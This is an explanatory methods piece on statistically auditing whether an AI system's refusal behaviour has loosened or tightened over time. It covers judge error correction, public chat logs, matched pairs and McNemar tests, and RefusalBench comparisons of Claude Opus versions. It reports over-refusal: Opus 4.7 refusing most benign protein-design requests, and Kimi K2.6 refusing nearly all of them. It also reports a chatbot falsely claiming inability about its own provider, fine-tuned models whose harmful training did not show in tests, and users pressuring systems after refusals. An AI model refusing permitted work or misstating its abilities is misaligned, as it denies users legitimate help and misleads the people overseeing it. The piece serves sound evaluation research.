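P = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

Suppose the true refusal rate is 60%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The measured rate is then 0.95 × 60% + 0.02 × 40% = 57.8%, which is close to the truth. The first term is the refusals the judge catches, and the second is the answers it mislabels as refusals. Now suppose the company releases a model that refuses just as often but in a new style, and the judge's sensitivity drops to 80%. The measured rate falls nine points to 48.8%, with no change in the true rate.

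The judge's error can also hide a loosening. If true refusals fall to 50% while the new model's answers become more apologetic, the judge may mistake more of those answers for refusals. If its specificity fell to 79.4%, the reported refusal rate would stay at 57.8%.

| | True refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 95% | 98% | 57.8% |
| April, new refusal style | 60% | 80% | 98% | 48.8% |
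| April, looser policy and apologetic answers | 50% | 95% | 79.4% | 57.8% |

Refusal style can change a lot in two years. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 0% to 4% by early 2026. A phrase list that relied on "sorry" would have lost nearly all its sensitivity over that period. One that included "I can't" would have missed fewer refusals, because most remained explicit.

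Model judges are sensitive to style too. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a model to rewrite replies in a storytelling style. Human labels barely changed, but the share of unsafe replies that one safety judge missed rose by 24 percentage points. That judge detected harmful content rather than refusals, so the effect may not be the same size for judges that detect refusals.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

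R = (P + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. With the right error rates for each date, the correction gives 60% in both January and April for the first two rows of the table. With January's sensitivity applied to April's replies, it gives (48.8 − 2) / 93, or 50.3%. The false fall grows from 9 points to 9.7 because the correction divides it by 0.93.

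The error is much larger with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models' answers to biology questions, where the algebra is the same with "correct" in place of "refused". The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second. By one judge's raw labels, it was 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left a margin of error too wide to be useful. That judge was barely better than chance on one of the two models. A good refusal judge should do better, but an auditor comparing two releases still has to check the judge on both.

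### The same request can get different replies

Even a perfect judge would face some randomness, because a model refuses a given request with some probability. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first released in December 2025, measured how much replies vary by putting 876 harmful requests to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). A judge model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or compliance.

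At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the label still differed between seeds for 7.8% of requests, averaged over the four models. At temperature 1 it differed for 19.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single reply got the same label as the majority of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, so a test with one reply per request would have misclassified about one request in 13. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

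Some of this variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of them. Small differences in how computers batch and round their calculations can also change a reply at temperature 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that such effects flipped 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts between runs, although the flips nearly cancelled out in the total. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in models that write out their reasoning first, the decision to refuse also depends partly on the reasoning the model happens to produce.

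Larsen tested only small models (7 to 12 billion parameters), so his figures don't apply directly to commercial systems. The best comparison is *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which took harmless requests that each model had refused once and sent them four more times. The share of these requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered was 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

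Retesting only the requests a system refused the first time can make the system look more permissive when it hasn't changed. Suppose a system refuses each request in one half of a set 90% of the time and each request in the other half 50% of the time. An auditor who keeps only the requests refused at the first attempt will see about 76% of them refused at the second. The fall from 100% comes entirely from how the auditor chose the requests. The auditor can avoid this by retesting the whole original set or by using a fresh round of replies as the baseline.

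### Working rules

An auditor should use the same judge at both dates, with the same model version, instructions and settings. When Larsen had two different models judge the same Llama replies, one counted 83.1% as refusals and the other 79.3%. An auditor who switched from the first to the second between January and April would have recorded a loosening of nearly four points. Judges can disagree even when their instructions are identical. Glass and Miron gave the same instructions to two models, and on 450 hand-labelled replies, one agreed with the human label 83.3% of the time and the other 50.7%. A model with public weights is a safer judge than a hosted one because the auditor can keep a copy.

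If the judge has to change, the new judge should also rescore the old transcripts. That is possible only if the auditor saved the full replies, as *RefusalBench* (2026) does, along with any stop codes and errors. Rescoring removes differences between judges, but a single judge can still recognise the old style of refusal better than the new style.

The auditor should collect several replies to each request at each date and compare the share refused, not the majority label. If the refusal rate for a request falls from 90% to 60%, the boundary for that request has loosened a lot, but the majority label is still "refusal". To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall for a single request, the auditor needs about 32 replies at each date. Fewer replies per request are enough if the auditor only wants to measure the average over a large set of requests.

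Finally, people who don't know the dates should check a random sample of replies from both periods, using a rule for partial answers written beforehand. The sample must include replies that the judge called answers, because checking only those it called refusals can't reveal the refusals it missed. In the example where sensitivity fell to 80%, suppose the auditor has 1,000 replies from each period, and people have identified 100 refusals and 100 answers in each to measure the judge's errors. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected change in the refusal rate has a margin of error of about 8.6 percentage points either way. Collecting ten times as many replies reduces the margin only to about 7.1 points. Using five times as many hand labels as well reduces it to about 3.5.

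## Using conversations that already exist

Accurate labels are useful only if the replies answer comparable requests. An auditor who starts after a suspected change has to find such requests in existing conversations.

### Two public collections

Two public collections are large enough to try this. WildChat comes from a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The chatbot let people use OpenAI's models for free if they agreed to the release of their conversations. The fullest version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), contains 4,743,336 conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from a free website where visitors could also compare two models side by side.

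| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 |
| Date of each conversation | Yes | No |
| Model | Exact version | Name, often without a version |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Yes | No |
| User | Hashed IP address, country, browser details | Nothing |
| Account status, memory, filter decisions | No | No |

A hashed IP address is a code computed from the user's internet address. It links conversations from the same connection without revealing the address.

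LMSYS-Chat-1M can't show whether a safety boundary loosened over time, because its conversations are undated. Its users are also unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe most of them as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial requests near the start.

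WildChat has the dates, but its chatbot used OpenAI's API, so the logs show how the models responded there and not on the ChatGPT website. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, notes that GPT-4 states its version correctly on the website, perhaps because of a system prompt or other hidden context. WildChat's users also didn't need an account, so the logs reveal little about someone like Adam Raine, whose ChatGPT account had months of stored memory.

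The freely available version of WildChat leaves out every conversation in which automatic moderation flagged any message, including the model's replies. Moderation is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a refusal, so this filter removes a larger share of harmful answers. If moderation flagged every answer to a certain request, the free version would contain only refusals of that request, however far the policy had loosened. An auditor therefore needs the full version, which requires a justified application and still leaves out conversations flagged for sexual content about minors.

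### A study built on chance refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used both collections to study how a refusal in a chatbot's first reply affects whether the user sends another message. Models refuse risky requests more often, and people who send those requests are less likely to continue whatever the reply, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what they had asked cut the gap to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

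The study depends on randomness in a model's word choice. Ten WildChat conversations opened with exactly the same request, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone decided who got the answer, users were in effect randomly assigned a refusal or an answer, and any consistent difference in what they did next must come from the refusal.

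Kireyev applied this to 354,127 conversations with 15 models. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so there were 19 pairings of model and conversation set, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The estimates assume there is no unrecorded confounder, meaning that nothing besides the request's text and risk score affects both the chance of refusal and the chance that the user continues. This is plausible for identical requests to one version of a model, but less so for requests that are only similar, since the model may react to a detail of wording that the measurements miss.

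### Matching requests across two dates

An auditor looking for loosening can use most of this method, but would compare January's requests with April's instead of refused requests with answered ones. The outcome would be whether the system refused.

The first step is to match requests by comparing their embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kireyev used embeddings of 1,024 numbers and measured how close two of them were by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. Kireyev also scored requests for risk with OpenAI's moderation software, which gives harmless messages scores close to zero, and analysed only those that scored above 0.01.

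Matching on the risk score alone works badly. It paired a request for Python code "to destroy world" with an exam question about the facial nerve because both scored about 0.012. Adding the embedding gave much better pairs, but one pair, with a similarity of 0.90, matched a request for something bad to say while cursing at neighbours with a request for something harmful to say while destroying someone's house. A model could answer the first and refuse the second without any change in its policy. An auditor should therefore also run the comparison on near-verbatim pairs, with a similarity of at least 0.99, to check whether the result holds.

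The risk scores for both dates have to come from the same version of the moderation software. OpenAI released a new version in August 2023, and Zheng and colleagues had already collected toxic messages that the previous version missed. If the scores came from different versions, the auditor could match a mild January request with a worse one from April.

### Reweighting and overlap

Matching discards requests that have no close partner. Reweighting keeps more of them by making January's requests resemble April's as a group. The auditor fits a model that estimates e(X), the probability that a request with text and risk score X came from April rather than January. The auditor then gives each January request the weight e(X) / (1 − e(X)), so the kinds of request that became more common by April count for more.

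Suppose the log has 1,000 requests from each month. In January, 800 were mild and 200 were risky, and the system refused 10% of the mild ones and 60% of the risky ones, or 20% overall. In April there were 500 of each, and it refused 10% and 40%, or 25% overall. The overall rate rose by five points because a larger share of April's requests were risky. To match April's mix, each mild January request gets a weight of 0.625 and each risky one a weight of 2.5, which raises January's refusal rate to 35%. On the same mix of requests, refusals therefore fell by ten points between January and April.

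Kireyev combines weights with predictions, in a method called augmented inverse-propensity weighting. For two dates it becomes:

change = April average of [Y − m(X)] − weighted January average of [Y − m(X)]

Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and m(X) is the predicted chance that the system would have refused that request in January. The first average compares April's replies with January's predicted behaviour, and the second corrects for errors in the predictions. In a large sample, the estimate is right if either m or e is right. To stop the models from memorising the data, Kireyev fits them on four-fifths of the conversations, uses them to predict the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth each time until every conversation has a prediction.

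None of this helps with requests that appear at only one date. If a template for tricking the model began to circulate in March, the January transcripts contain nothing to compare it with, and e(X) will be close to 1. The usual remedy is to drop requests for which e(X) is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The auditor should report how many requests this removes, because the conclusion no longer covers them. In Kireyev's study, where the corresponding number is the predicted chance of refusal, the problem was worst for Llama-2-13B-chat. It refused 68% of risky requests, and nearly half of them had a predicted chance of refusal above 90%. The estimated effect on users was 24.5 points with all the requests and 18.0 after trimming.

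Large weights also reduce the amount of usable data. In the example above, 1,000 reweighted January requests carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. This *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Kireyev set a minimum of 100 for it.

Poor overlap is a serious problem in WildChat because its mix of requests changed so much. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of its conversations between spring 2023 and August 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. They ended their analysis in August 2024 because huge batches of near-identical prompts, apparently from people using the chatbot as a free API, dominated the later data.

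Conversations from the same user are not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Using 29,936 GPT-3.5 conversations, Kireyev estimated that a refusal made users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Treating every conversation as independent gave a 95% interval from 6.0 to 10.3 points. Accounting for the many conversations that came from the same addresses widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2. An auditor comparing transcripts from different dates should make the same adjustment, because otherwise a few persistent users could make the boundary appear to have loosened.

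### The assumption that gets stronger

An auditor can't use the part of Kireyev's method that relies on chance refusals. When one version of a model refuses a request and answers an identical one, the model's own randomness may have decided which user got which reply. But requests weren't randomly assigned to January or April, and the people who sent them in April may have had different accounts, instructions or histories. To call a difference between matched requests a loosening, the auditor has to assume that the requests came from the same mix of contexts at both dates, which text and risk scores can't confirm.

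A single before-and-after pair is also nearly useless as evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same request by chance. One WildChat user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question about designing a war game twice in the same month, and the model refused once and answered once. If the messages had been sent three months apart, the difference would have looked like a change of policy.

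Matching requests from the same hashed address holds more of the context fixed, but few addresses allow it. After removing addresses that several people probably shared, Hicke and Tomlinson had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address. A household can also share one address, and one person can have several.

The auditor can at least calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. Kireyev uses a sensitivity analysis developed by Paul Rosenbaum. Its main quantity, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which a hidden difference could multiply the odds of refusal between two matched conversations. At Γ = 1, the two conversations were equally likely to be the refused one. The analyst raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant. By convention, a result is considered strong if it is still significant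 at Γ = 3, and six of Kireyev's 13 main estimates met that standard under at least one way of matching.

In a comparison of dates, Γ is the factor by which hidden context could change the odds that a request came from April. Suppose the auditor finds 100 matched pairs in which the system refused only one request, and in 70 of them it refused the January request. If neither policy nor context had changed, the expected number would be 50. The result stays significant at the 5% level only up to a Γ of about 1.6.

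In the earlier example of an unchanged policy, the share of requests from professionals rose from 30% to 70%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 5.4. If the auditor had matched on text alone, that shift would have made January's request the refused one in about 73% of such pairs, which is enough to explain the whole result. The conventional threshold of 3 may therefore be too lenient for a chat service whose users change quickly.

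### Three releases of GPT-4

Kireyev's data includes three date-stamped versions of GPT-4, all long outdated, that WildChat offered at different times. "Risky" here means a moderation score above 0.01, and the riskiest tenth scored at least 0.571.

| Release | Period in WildChat | Refusals of all risky requests | Refusals in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (0314) | April–June 2023 | 4.1% | 11% |
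| November 2023 (1106) | November 2023–March 2024 | 16.3% | 42% |
| January 2024 (0125) | January–May 2024 | 9.3% | 26% |

OpenAI may well have made GPT-4 much stricter in 2023 and then loosened it in early 2024. Looking within one band of risk rules out the simplest alternative, that users began to send fewer high-scoring requests. But two requests with the same score can be very different, and the table doesn't match them by text.

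Refusal rates can change substantially within a single release. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the November version's refusal rate for risky requests rose from 8.4% to 25.4%, even though the model version stayed the same and the sampling settings were practically constant. That 17-point rise is about as large as the 16-point fall in the riskiest tenth between the last two releases. An auditor who assumed that the requests had also stayed the same would have reported a sharp tightening of the safety boundary.

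Kireyev's explanation is that the requests changed. Adding the date barely improved predictions of refusals that already used the text and risk score. This is good evidence but leaves some room for doubt, because the text can reveal the date if certain templates were popular in certain months. OpenAI could also have changed its filters while the version number stayed the same.

### Users who reword or leave

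The requests in a log depend partly on what the system refused before. Kireyev used a model to classify the messages that users sent after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and about 20% tried to trick or pressure the system into complying, compared with 6.5% after an answer. In the GPT-3.5 group, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which made the system reply again, often with what it had just refused. An auditor who counts every reply can therefore count both a refusal and an answer to the same request from one conversation, so comparing only first replies is safer.

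Chance refusals within one version show how strongly refusals shape the log. The November 2023 version refused 16.3% of risky requests, and each refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 13.4 percentage points, which implies about two fewer second messages per 100 conversations. This effect is small, but it covers only the rest of that conversation and doesn't show how many people came back the next week with different wording or never came back.

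If users learn to replace a blunt request with a careful one, the overall refusal rate falls, but matching by text still compares blunt requests with blunt ones, as long as some people keep sending them. Users who leave are harder to account for, because those who stay may be the ones the system treats more leniently. Suppose equal numbers of people send the same request from two hidden contexts, and the system refuses 90% in one and 50% in the other, or 70% overall. If everyone who is refused gives up and everyone else asks again, the refusal rate falls to about 57% in the second round, even though the texts are identical and the policy hasn't changed.

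A real loosening can also leave the overall refusal rate unchanged if people who had given up hear that the system has relaxed and return with requests near the new limit. The auditor should therefore track how many requests of each kind arrive as well as how many the system refuses. If a topic nearly vanishes from the log after a wave of refusals, the later sample is probably self-selected.

The best evidence on how quickly people change suggests that new users affect overall trends more than existing users' learning does. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals' habits changed little, and the trends across all users were about three times as large because later arrivals behaved differently from the start. They also cite *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of WildChat, as finding that people settle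 into their ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. Neither finding is about refusals, and someone whose request fails has more reason to change than the average user. Still, an auditor should check whether a fall in refusals also appears among people who used the service at both dates. If it appears only among new users, a change in who uses the service is the likelier explanation.

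### One long conversation

Sometimes only one person's log is available. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, analysed one 86-turn conversation in Korean between the researcher and a commercial chatbot, which the paper calls Model-Z. Lee labelled each turn as normal performance, a refusal that claimed inability, or a statement by the model about its own role.

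The model mostly performed normally until about turn 30. It analysed the Korean market for AI hiring tools in detail and assessed several companies. When Lee later asked for similar judgments about the model's own provider, the model said it had no access to internal documents, although it had not needed them to assess the other companies. It refused more often as Lee asked more of these questions.

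The model could evidently do this kind of analysis, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation for the refusals. A policy that depends on the subject is a reasonable hypothesis. Lee considers three other explanations (keyword filters, missing information and caution about legal liability) and argues that none accounts for the whole pattern, but accepts that legal caution is compatible with it.

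We can't tell from the conversation whether the subject or the length mattered, because most of the questions about the provider came in the later turns. By then Lee was also pressing the model about its contradictions, which is a third change of context. Asking the same question about the provider in one fresh conversation and about another company in a second would remove both problems. The model agreed that its behaviour was inconsistent, but this adds little evidence because Lee had just argued the same thing.

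Lee looked for conversations in which the language model refused questions about its provider but answered similar ones about others, so finding that pattern doesn't show how common it is. Lee also fitted a mathematical model in which a hidden "gap" between pressure and competence drives the refusals. This meant estimating 86 hidden values from 86 labels, so the smoothness of the curve depended on a setting that Lee chose. Lee picked one that, in turns labelled as the language model's statements about itself, gave that label an average probability of about 0.5. These intermediate probabilities are therefore largely a product of that choice and not independent evidence of a transition.

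Lee presents the study as a source of hypotheses and makes no claim about causes or about other users and models. The study also can't show whether a safety boundary loosened or tightened, because Lee had no earlier conversation with the same questions at the same point for comparison.

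## Asking the same thing in pairs

An auditor who can send requests doesn't have to search old conversations for comparable ones. They can send the same request twice and change only one thing. In a *context pair*, the auditor sends both requests on the same day and changes one feature of the context. They might ask about drug doses once as a user who claims to be a nurse and once as a user who gives no occupation. If the system consistently treats the two differently, its policy depends on that feature. In a *date pair*, the auditor keeps the context the same and sends the request on two dates, or to two versions of the system. A consistent difference then means the policy has changed. In both kinds of pair, the auditor decides how many requests come from each context, so a shift in the mix of users can't produce the result.

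### Crossing context with date

A context pair can't show how old a difference is. If the system refuses professionals 10% of the time in April and anonymous users 50%, the company may have treated them this way for years, or it may have relaxed both rates in March. A date pair in one context can't show what happened in the other. To answer both questions, the auditor needs the refusal rate in both contexts at both dates, which makes a two-by-two table. Starting from the earlier example's rates of 20% and 80%, April could turn out in at least three ways:

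| | Professionals | Anonymous users |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 80% |
| April, policy unchanged | 20% | 80% |
| April, loosened in both contexts | 10% | 50% |
| April, loosened for anonymous users only | 20% | 50% |

Each April row forms a two-by-two table with the January row. Reading down a column tests for change between January and April, and reading across a row measures dependence on context. The system treats the two groups differently in every row, so showing that refusals depend on context doesn't rule out a loosening. An auditor who tested only as a professional would miss the loosening in the last row.

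Reporting all four refusal rates is safer than saying which context loosened more, because the answer depends on how the drop is measured. Where both contexts loosened, the rate fell from 20% to 10% for professionals and from 80% to 50% for anonymous users. The drop was larger for anonymous users in percentage points (30 versus 10), but larger for professionals as a share of the original rate (half versus three-eighths).

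In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, even a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved in tests like one trained only on correct advice. The same copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off. An auditor who tested only with reasoning on would have found no change until the share reached 90%.

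An auditor needs one of two things to fill the January cells: answers collected at the time, usually from a fixed set of requests repeated at intervals, or an old version that the company still offers. Context pairs work better when the auditor sends the two trials minutes apart, in new conversations and in random order. Otherwise an update between them could look like an effect of context.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

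Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests in January and the same 200 in April, in the same context, and gets one reply to each:

| | Refused in April | Answered in April |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in January | 90 | 40 |
| Answered in January | 10 | 60 |

The refusal rate fell from 65% (130 of 200) to 50% (100 of 200). The 90 requests that the system refused both times count equally towards both rates, and the 60 that it answered both times count towards neither. The 15-point fall therefore comes entirely from the *discordant pairs*, in which the system refused the request in one trial and answered it in the other. The system switched from refusing to answering in 40 pairs and from answering to refusing in 10, so the fall is (40 − 10) / 200, or 15%.

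Chance alone would produce some discordant pairs. If a request's refusal probability is r₁ in January and r₂ in April, the chance of a refusal followed by an answer is r₁(1 − r₂), and the chance of an answer followed by a refusal is (1 − r₁)r₂. These are equal exactly when r₁ = r₂. So if the policy hasn't changed, each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, even if the system refuses some requests far more often than others.

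Let b be the number of pairs that went from refused to answered, and c the number that went the other way. With no change, b should be about half of b + c, with a standard deviation of half the square root of b + c. Its distance from that half is (b − c)/2. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation and squaring gives the statistic that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the policy hasn't changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is 30²/50 = 18, which is strong evidence of a loosening. A standard test that ignored the pairing would give only 9.2 from the same replies, because it would treat differences between requests as noise.

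The formula is an approximation, and the choice of version of the test matters when few pairs disagree. Suppose the system answers five requests that it used to refuse and refuses none that it used to answer. The formula gives a p-value of 0.025, while an exact calculation from coin tosses gives 0.0625, so only the first is below the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found the exact one too conservative. They favour the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.031 here.

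McNemar's test detects only net movement. If the system starts answering 20 requests it used to refuse and starts refusing 20 it used to answer, the statistic is zero, although the boundary has moved for 40 requests. An auditor can check for this with what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. If sending the same 200 requests twice in one day produces only six discordant pairs, then 40 between January and April need an explanation, even if 20 went each way.

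### Three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* used this test to compare versions of one company's models. In May 2026 its researchers put 141 requests about computational protein design to 19 models from companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests came in 47 sets of three. Each set repeated one task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, with three different targets:

- *Benign* requests named an ordinary human protein.
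- *Borderline* requests named a protein from a dangerous pathogen.
- *Dual-use* requests named a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens, where the same work could serve medicine or weapons.

The researchers sent each request to each model five times with the same short system prompt, and three judge models labelled the replies by majority vote. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The panel included three successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

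| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

The researchers matched 703 trials across the three versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on six, three in each direction, so McNemar's statistic is zero. Opus 4.7 refused 112 trials that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered only one that Opus 4.6 had refused. The statistic for that pair is (112 − 1)²/113, or 109.0. This was a tightening, but a loosening with the two counts swapped would have given the same statistic.

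The published value is 107.08 because it includes a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. The same correction gives 0.17 for the even split of 3 against 3, so that 0.17 isn't evidence of a difference.

To compare all three versions at once, they used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. A joint test guards against picking out the largest of several differences and treating it as the only one examined. If C is a version's number of refusals, R is the number of versions that refused a given trial, and k is the number of versions:

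Q = k(k − 1) × Σ (C − average C)² / Σ R(k − R)

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused equally often, and Opus 4.7 refused on 111 more trials than either, so the three totals differ from their average by −37, −37 and +74. The squares of these differences add up to 8,214, and multiplying by 3 × 2 gives 49,284, the numerator of Q. In the denominator, each trial on which the versions disagreed adds 2, and the rest add nothing. The three pairwise comparisons have 6, 113 and 113 discordant trials, and each trial with a disagreement is counted in two of them, so there are 116 such trials. Q is therefore 49,284/232, or 212.4, which matches the published figure. If the versions did not really differ, Q would average about 2.

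### Five replies to one request

These statistics overstate the evidence because they treat all 703 trials as independent. When the researchers took the majority label of each request's five replies, 23 requests went from answered to refused between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and none went the other way. Those 23 requests could produce up to 115 discordant trials, so the 112 are probably almost all repeats of the same 23 changes. Sending each request 50 times would have raised the count above 1,000 without testing any new requests.

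*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction for such clusters as a sliding scale. If the scores in a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each score counts separately. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated replies by resampling whole questions. Kaplan applies the same rule to paraphrases, treating six wordings of one question as a single unit.

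McNemar's test has an adjusted form for this situation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which had several paired answers from each patient and relative, gives a version by Durkalski and colleagues. For each request, take the difference between its discordant trials in the two directions and divide by its number of trials, which gives a score D between −1 and 1. The statistic is then:

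(Σ D)² / Σ D²

If 23 requests changed on all five trials and the rest stayed the same, this gives 23²/23 = 23, about a fifth of 109. The simple count of 23 to 0 gives the same value. A value of 23 is still very strong evidence, since 23 fair coins all land the same way only about once in four million attempts.

The majority count is safe but misses any change that doesn't flip the majority. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* uses a test that keeps the answer rates and takes the difference between two conditions for each request. If the conditions had no effect, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. With one reply per condition, this is the exact version of McNemar's test. Extra requests usually improve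 precision more than extra replies. In the same study, with ten replies each, going from 10 requests to 60 cut one margin of error from 19.4 points to 8.7, whereas with 60 requests, going from one reply to ten cut it only from 12.9 to 8.6.

Requests can also be too alike to count separately. The 23 in RefusalBench came from shared templates, so one new rule about a type of task could have changed the responses to several at once. But they covered seven of the eight task types, and the Anthropic models already refused everything in the eighth. A very cautious count would treat each type as a single case. Even then, all seven would move in the same direction by chance only about once in 64 times, so the tightening is still the best explanation.

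The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. RefusalBench also estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies', after allowing for task and risk. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 with requests as the unit, but widens to 5.7 to 77.6 with models as the unit, because only four of the models were Anthropic's. The researchers rightly say that a claim about companies should use the wider interval.

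### What the comparison measured

The researchers interpret their results as measuring Anthropic's access path rather than the model's weights. The access path is everything between the user and the model, including the system prompt and filters before or after the model's reply. Of 2,223 refusals by the four Anthropic models, 2,218 had "safety policy" as the recorded reason. The researchers take this as a sign that a few standard refusals were applied to many requests.

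That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rules automatically gave this reason to any reply that a provider's filter had blocked. The blocks themselves are better evidence, since every Anthropic refusal on a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests was a filter block. An auditor therefore can't conclude from these results that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 to be more cautious.

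The researchers also tested all three versions in the same month, May 2026, so they measured how the versions differed then, not how Opus 4.5 behaved when it was new. If Anthropic had changed a filter that all its models share, every version would have changed together and the comparison would not have revealed it. A shared filter is plausible, since Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, all refused between 32% and 34% of the benign requests. Comparing versions side by side is a good way to learn what a user gains or loses by switching, but an auditor needs replies collected on two different dates to tell whether the service itself has changed.

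### More willing, or worse at telling requests apart

A fall in refusals can mean that a system has become more willing to answer everything, or that it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing, helps distinguish the two. It is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A system that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1, and a system that refuses both at the same rate scores 0.

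Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, so J is 0.6. After an update, refusals fall in one of three ways:

| After the update | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| More willing in general | 70% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 60% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Better at telling them apart | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |

All three count as loosening, but few people would object to the last. Models can also rank very differently on J than on overall refusal rate. In RefusalBench, Kimi K2.6 refused the most but had a J of only 0.04, because it refused nearly all the benign requests too. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals and had the highest J, 0.79.

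For Claude Opus, J fell from 0.667 in version 4.6 to 0.234 in version 4.7. The entire fall came from more refusals of benign requests, because version 4.6 already refused every dual-use request. The researchers call this a regression in calibration and not a safety improvement. That is fair for these requests, since users with harmless research projects lost access and the model refused no more dual-use requests than before.

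It doesn't follow that Opus 4.7 is worse at telling the requests apart. J can fall through general caution alone when one of the rates is stuck at 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has separate measures for the two things. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to refusals. If H is the refusal rate for unsafe requests, F is the rate for safe ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

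d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater general tendency to refuse. In the example above, d′ is 1.8 both before the update and in the "more willing" case, and only c changes.

With the paper's standard adjustment for rates of 100%, Opus 4.6 has a d′ of about 3.3. If Opus 4.7 had kept the same d′ and only become more cautious, it would have refused all but about three in 100,000 dual-use requests. In 235 trials, that would look the same as 100%, so J would have fallen to 0.234 anyway.

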